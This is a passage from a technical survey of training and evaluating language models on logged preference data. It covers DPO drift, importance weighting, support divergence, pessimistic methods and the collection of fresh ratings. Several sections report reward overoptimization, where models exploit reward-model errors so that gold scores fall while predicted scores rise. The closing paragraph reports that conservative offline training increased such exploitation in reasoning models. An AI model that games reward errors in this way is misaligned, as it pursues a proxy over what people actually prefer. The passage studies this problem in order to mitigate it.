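| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | infinite |

Online training with a KL penalty leads to the first row, because any probability on C makes the penalty infinite. If softmax gives C a reference probability of e^−50 instead of zero, the second row has a KL divergence of about 24 nats, so the penalty still strongly discourages it. DPO never samples C, so its loss is the same for all three rows.

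Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even when DPO has learned the logged answers almost perfectly. If its implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B, and β = 0.1, both probabilities are e^−1, or 37%, of their ideal values, and the remaining 63% of the output goes to C.

In a simulation with 500 possible answers, Song and colleagues collected 10,000 preference pairs covering only half of them. As DPO trained, the average probability of the answers outside the log increased, even though the data contained no information about their quality. This drift isn't always harmful. In another simulation, 100 answers shared 16 features, and the log covered 50 answers that together provided information about every feature. Both DPO and online training correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the log, while logged preferred answers became less likely. Unlike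 the first simulation, this one had latent positivity, meaning that shared features let the ratings of logged answers predict the quality of new ones.

Measurements on language models confirm that DPO can overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the earlier reinforcement learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization. Win rates can start to fall before the model has seen all the training data once.

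Song and colleagues propose a partial remedy called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on logged pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the new model's own answers, which need no labels. With this penalty, the win rate on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats, which is still much too large for the log to provide direct evidence about the new model's typical answers.

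Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the new model is most useful when the best answers are unlikely under the reference model. When those answers are likely, offline training can work well. Online training therefore helps most where the reward model has the fewest similar answers to learn from.

### Weighting the preference loss

Importance weights can also correct DPO directly. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by the product of the two answers' importance weights, measured against the reference model. If the new model and the reference model have the same support, the expected loss equals that of DPO on pairs from the new model, and the part that limits drift again has the same gradient as the KL divergence. Weighted preference optimization, an earlier method, uses only the new model's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if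 the logging model gives every answer the same probability. In their tests, weighted preference optimization beat DPO on summaries with Pythia 1B, 47.0% to 43.7%, but did worse than DPO in both chat experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights to control their variance. (The text describes a maximum, but the printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, which would set a minimum.) They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model for both labelling and evaluation. With a weak KL constraint, most existing methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, whereas the weighted version kept improving or levelled off. Its KL divergence stopped increasing at about 30 nats.

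They also trained on human preference data and on UltraFeedback. The results include the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues.

| Method | Win rate on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| Chi-squared | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The improvement over DPO is consistent but modest, and the chi-squared method did better on AlpacaEval. The results also don't show that the weights recover the loss on the new model's answers. On summaries, the best cap on the log-weight was 1, a factor of 2.7. At 30 nats, the log almost certainly contains none of the new model's typical answers.

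Nguyen and colleagues offer the more plausible explanation that the weights act as automatic early stopping. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, and the average weight fell during training. If each answer becomes a tenth as likely, the pair's weight drops to 0.01, so the pair has little further effect. Training therefore slows and moves less probability to answers that nobody has rated, but the model still learns nothing about whether people would like them.

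## What can be done when the log does not cover the outputs?

If the new model gives answers that the logging model could not have given, training on the log fails because of bias. Sachdeva and colleagues measure the problem with the support divergence, which is the new model's total probability of unsupported answers, averaged over prompts:

$$D(\pi\mid\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y\mid x)=0}\pi(y\mid x)\Bigr].$$

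In the example with answers A, B and C, it is 0.3, the new model's probability of C. Their theorem considers a developer who picks the model with the highest inverse propensity estimate from some family that includes the logging model. For some ratings between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the chosen model can fall short of the best one by at least

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\max_\pi D(\pi\mid\pi_0),$$

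even with unlimited data. The proof gives every logged answer the lowest rating and every unlogged answer the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, all models then have an estimate of 0, so training may return the logging model, whose true average really is 0. With enough training, a language model could write almost nothing that the log contains, so the maximum divergence is close to 1 and the possible loss is nearly the whole rating scale. As in evaluation, neither a larger log nor clipping removes this error.

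The estimate can also make a bad model look good. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, ratings run from −1 to 0. A good model has a true average of −0.1, and a bad one has a true average of −0.7 and a support divergence of 0.6. If people would rate all the bad model's unsupported answers −1, those answers account for −0.6 of its −0.7 average. The estimate leaves them out and gives the bad model −0.1, which matches the good model's true average, so training can return either model.

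### Forbid, extrapolate or restrict

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies on logs made from CIFAR10, an image dataset with ten classes, and from credit-card fraud records. They set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero and varied how many actions this removed.

The most direct remedy is to forbid unsupported answers by setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In the three-answer example, the self-normalised estimate of 0.86 is correct for the resulting model. In the experiments, forbidding actions did poorly and benefited least from extra data, probably because it often removed the best action.

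For text, the developer would have to run the logging model alongside the new one and, at each step, exclude every token that the logging model's sampler would have excluded. After several rounds of training on new logs, the developer would have to run every earlier logging model too. This restriction also doesn't fix practical overlap failure, since it still allows an answer with a logging probability of e^−50.

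Another remedy is to extrapolate by filling in ratings for the missing answers. Each can be given the lowest possible rating, which is the cautious choice, or a predicted rating, as in the doubly robust estimate. In the experiments, predicted ratings usually worked better, but the methods that relied on the prediction model became much less accurate when Sachdeva and colleagues hid some of the input features from it. Extrapolation is easy for text because the new model can generate the missing answers and a reward model can score them, but the log provides no bound on the error in those scores.

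They recommend restricting training to models whose support divergence is at most some limit κ. With κ = 0.1, a model may give C up to 10% of the time, so on a 0-to-1 scale the missing answers can bias its estimate by at most 0.1. The mean weight on the log falls as the unsupported share grows, so training can enforce the limit by keeping that mean between about 1 − κ and 1. In practice, the developer does this by adding a constant to every rating. A larger constant makes logged answers more attractive relative to unlogged ones, and the developer tries several constants to find one that satisfies the limit.

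This method did well on both datasets and needed no prediction model. With 81% of actions unsupported on CIFAR10, its accuracy was 84.7% when Sachdeva and colleagues chose the constant from the log alone and 85.2% when they chose it using the true labels.

The guarantee requires too many records to be practical for text. It holds with probability at least $1-2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2p_{\min}^2)$, where $n$ is the log size, ε is a safety margin and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero logging probability. With ε = 0.1 and the experiments' $p_{\min}$ of 0.01, 95% confidence requires about 1.8 million records. With the same ε and a $p_{\min}$ of e^−50, it requires about 5 × 10^45. A language model developer should instead run the weight-limit check on fresh answers during training.

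### Reporting a range

A developer who has to evaluate a fixed model can report the range of values that the log allows, such as 0.6 to 0.9 in the three-answer example. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow it by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. If two cases are a distance $d$ apart, their averages may differ by at most $Ld$, where the analyst chooses $L$. Each missing rating $r$ must then satisfy

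$$\max_j\,(\hat r_j-L\,d_j)\;\le\;r\;\le\;\min_j\,(\hat r_j+L\,d_j),$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the estimated average rating of supported case $j$ and $d_j$ is its distance from the missing one.

Khan and colleagues measure distance between the people or situations that receive the same action. For text, the natural equivalent is the distance between the embeddings of whole answers. Suppose C is 0.2 from B and 0.5 from A. With L = 1, C's rating must be at least 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the new model's average is between 0.84 and 0.9. With L = 2, the average is between 0.78 and 0.9, and with L = 5 the assumption no longer narrows the range.

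They tested the method on clicks from the Yahoo front page, which had shown articles at random. They simulated a more selective logging policy, then used its records to evaluate policies that showed some of the missing articles. Overlap failed for 4.3% to 16.8% of the visits. With L = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than without the smoothness assumption. A prediction model alone overestimated the click rates, and the ranges widened as the model's error grew.

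A developer can use the log to rule out values of L that are too small, but not to confirm that a value is large enough. In a test on biological data, L = 1 and L = 2 looked plausible in small samples, but larger samples usually contradicted them. Ratings may also vary more sharply among missing answers than among logged ones. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest working out how much smoothness a decision requires. In the three-answer example, the new model is better than the logging model if C's rating is above about 0.17, and the rating is certain to be above that if L is below about 4.2. The developer then only has to judge whether that limit on L is plausible.

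Such ranges are hard to narrow for long texts. Khan and colleagues warn that most points in a high-dimensional space are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. They prove that the squared error in estimating the bounds from $n$ data points can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. At that rate, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data in 5 dimensions and about 2 × 10^15 times as much in 100. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a developer would need to summarise each answer by a few features that plausibly determine its rating.

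### Choosing the best guaranteed value

A pessimistic method chooses the model with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate, as the Safe Improvement rule does for best-of-N sampling. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply this idea to training. Write $\hat Q(\pi)$ for a policy's estimated value, $Q(\pi)$ for its true value, and $R(\pi)$ for its margin of error. If all the margins hold, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest lower bound satisfies

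$$Q(\hat\pi)\ge\hat Q(\hat\pi)-R(\hat\pi)\ge\hat Q(\pi^*)-R(\pi^*)\ge Q(\pi^*)-2R(\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The shortfall therefore depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. Bad policies can have terrible overlap without causing harm, because their wide margins keep the method from choosing them. Ordinary training on estimates needs good overlap for every policy it considers, since any of them might look best by luck.

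The method requires the propensity of every possible action, including those not taken, so a developer needs the logging model itself. The margin also grows with the complexity of the set of policies. The paper tested the method on choices among a limited number of actions, in simulations and on 33 real datasets. For a language model, the best policy may be many nats from the log, in which case the guarantee would be weak.

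Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that a KL penalty of strength β is enough to learn from a log without pessimism, but their bound on the data required contains the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$, where $H$ is the number of decisions in a row. For one decision and β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million. Adding pessimism removes this factor. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning without pessimism needs so much data.

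Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that a method using the measured ratings without correction can do badly when β is small and the log contains many rarely seen actions, even if the log covers the best policy well. A pessimistic method avoids this failure. Suppose the reference model gives a usual answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 10,000 rare answers. Ratings are 0 or 1. The usual answer gets a 1 half the time, and each rare answer gets a 1 a tenth of the time. In a log of 10,000 records, about 310 rare answers have received only ratings of 1, nearly always a single one. At β = 0.1, the uncorrected method produces a model that gives these answers 82% of the time. That model's true average rating is 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. A pessimistic method that treats an answer with a single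 rating as possibly worth 0 would give the usual answer about 99% of the time, for a true average of almost 0.5.

### Pessimism for language models

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply pessimism to individual tokens in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They train one network both to score answers and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, any token outside the support of the data distribution gets the lowest possible value, and other tokens keep their ordinary values. Because softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, the method needs a cut-off in practice to decide which tokens count as unsupported. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every move away from the starting model, including moves towards answers that the reward model can judge well.

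The reward model was more accurate on answers that were supported by this definition. It agreed with the "gold" model, which stood in for people, on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues then trained Alpaca 7B against reward models of three sizes. With most of the existing methods, including KL penalties and ensembles of four reward models, the gold score eventually fell while the predicted score kept rising. They explain that all the models in an ensemble can overrate the same unfamiliar answer. With their own method, both scores rose throughout, even at larger KL distances.

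Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated rater is more consistent than people are. They also point out that a new kind of prompt may have no supported answer at all. Token support also doesn't detect an answer whose tokens are each ordinary in context but whose features never appear together in the log, such as great length and a wrong conclusion.

Pessimism can also guide best-of-N sampling. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score when an answer is unlike the model's typical ones, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a statistical lower bound on each score, and its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best answers. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the reward model predicts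 a distribution of possible scores, and a formula converts it into a single adjusted reward for training. All three methods rely on the uncertainty being larger where the reward model is wrong, which can't be checked from the log for answers it doesn't contain.

### Asking people again

Collecting new ratings of the new model's own answers directly supplies the feedback missing from the log. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can help by training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on choices between pairs of answers. The offline version collected all its pairs from the starting model, then trained a reward model and the language model. The online version collected choices between the latest model's answers in batches of 64 and updated both models after each batch. The most advanced version also estimated how uncertain the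 reward model was and used this to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million choices.

Fresh answers only partly explain the online methods' results. These methods also add a small positive amount to each training signal, and without it performance collapsed after a number of batches. The choices came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can respond instantly. People would slow down the training, which needs new ones after every 64 choices. A compromise is to collect a new log periodically, as Asghari and colleagues did every 25,600 choices. More frequent collection works better but means retraining more often.

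Better coverage may not be the main benefit of online methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online methods, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain it. Models trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, offers a possible reason. Some mistakes happen only after the model has written an unusual opening, which a fixed set of answers may never include.

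### Spending a small budget

If the goal is to evaluate one model, the developer should collect most of the new ratings on answers that the log covers badly. In the three-answer example, suppose the ratings of A and B are already known precisely and individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rating 100 random answers from the new model gives a standard error of 0.05. Rating C 100 times instead reduces the standard error to 0.3 × 0.5/10 = 0.015. Nine ratings of C are enough to match the 0.05.

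For real text, the developer can set a limit on the importance weight, use the log for answers below it and collect fresh ratings for answers above it. With a limit of 10 and 10,000 logged answers rated from 0 to 1, the part of the estimate that comes from the log has a standard error of at most about 0.03. If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed, 44% of the new model's output is above the limit at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Estimating the part above the limit then takes about a fifth as many fresh ratings as a random sample of all the output would need for the same precision. At 10 nats, 96% of the output is above the limit and this method needs only 8% fewer ratings, so it is simpler to rate a random sample. A few fresh ratings of well-covered answers are useful in either case, to check that people still judge such answers as they did when the log was made.

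Comparisons collected for training should be allocated differently. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) directs them at the differences in reward that matter most for improving the model. It isn't worth paying to find out which of two bad answers is worse. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus that steers the model towards answers whose quality earlier comparisons left uncertain.

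*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log to estimate the rewards of well-covered actions and tries only the other actions on new cases. If the log covers L of K actions well, the part of the bound on lost reward that comes from new trials grows with the square root of K − L instead of the square root of K. The method learns about each action separately, so it can't handle the huge number of possible texts without grouping them.

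Better-chosen comparisons don't always produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that such comparisons clearly improved reward models for 12 simulated control tasks, but the policies trained with those reward models performed about the same.

### Designing the next log

A developer who is about to collect feedback can prevent some of these problems. Besides the propensity, the log should record the model version, system prompt and sampling settings. The sampler should also give some answers it would otherwise exclude. Suppose the logging model in the three-answer example had given C 2% of the time, in place of A. A log of 10,000 answers would contain about 200 ratings of C, and C would contribute only about 0.01 to the standard error of the new model's average rating. Even if people hated C, the average rating during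 logging would drop only from 0.65 to 0.64.

Khan and colleagues note that choosing actions uniformly at random guarantees overlap but can be ethically or financially prohibitive. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that logging policies tend to exclude actions because they are bad. Paid raters can judge risky answers without exposing users to them.

Sampling without truncation fixes exact overlap failure but not practical overlap failure. Including a small share of answers from a candidate model in the log is more useful. If 5% of the logged answers come from the candidate, using mixture propensities keeps all its weights at or below 20. The candidate must already exist when the answers are logged, so each new generation of models needs its own share of the log.

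### Comparing the options

| Option | Main assumption | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid unsupported answers | The log contains good enough answers | Running old models alongside the new one | Losing the best answers |
| Predict missing ratings | The reward model extrapolates well | Little beyond computing | Errors of unknown size |
| Limit the unsupported share | A small share of unknown answers is tolerable | Monitoring fresh answers during training | Rare but very harmful answers |
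| Report a range | Ratings have known limits, or vary smoothly | A less definite result | A range too wide to support a decision |
| Optimise a lower bound | The margins of error are honest | Some real improvements | Mistakes the margins don't reflect |
| Collect fresh ratings | Raters can judge the new answers | Money and time | Raters' own biases, and rare answers |
| Randomise the next log | Future models will resemble the added answers | Some worse answers for users | Models that move further than expected |

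These options work well together. Computing a range takes almost no effort and shows whether the missing answers could change the decision. If they could, fresh ratings are the only option in the table that shows what people think of the new model's current answers. The other options either avoid those answers or rely on assumptions about them.

### Does caution block real improvements?

Several researchers object that methods that stay close to the log also keep its faults. Tran-The and colleagues note that restricting the search to supported actions can miss the best one. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which studies replies to online reviews, argues that overly strict constraints hold a model close to mediocre examples. Its method loosens these constraints but still keeps the model within the support of the data.

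One argument for caution is a proof by Jin and colleagues that, in the worst case, no method using the same data can do substantially better than their pessimistic one. A less cautious method may do better in a particular case, but a developer can't tell from the log in advance whether it will.

A developer can also make large changes cautiously, by limiting each round of training and collecting a new log after it. Suppose the logging model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, and each round can make an answer at most ten times as likely. A log of 10,000 answers contains about ten copies, enough to show that people like it. Over three rounds, the answer's probability can rise to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably be missing from the first log, so increasing its probability would depend on a reward model that scores it highly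 based on similar answers.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training made reasoning models exploit reward errors more during later online training, although many researchers had expected it to make that stage safer. The rewards came from three small reward models, not from people. Conservative offline training therefore does not prevent such exploitation when a model later trains on a reward model's scores for outputs the log does not cover. The developer needs fresh human ratings during that later stage too.
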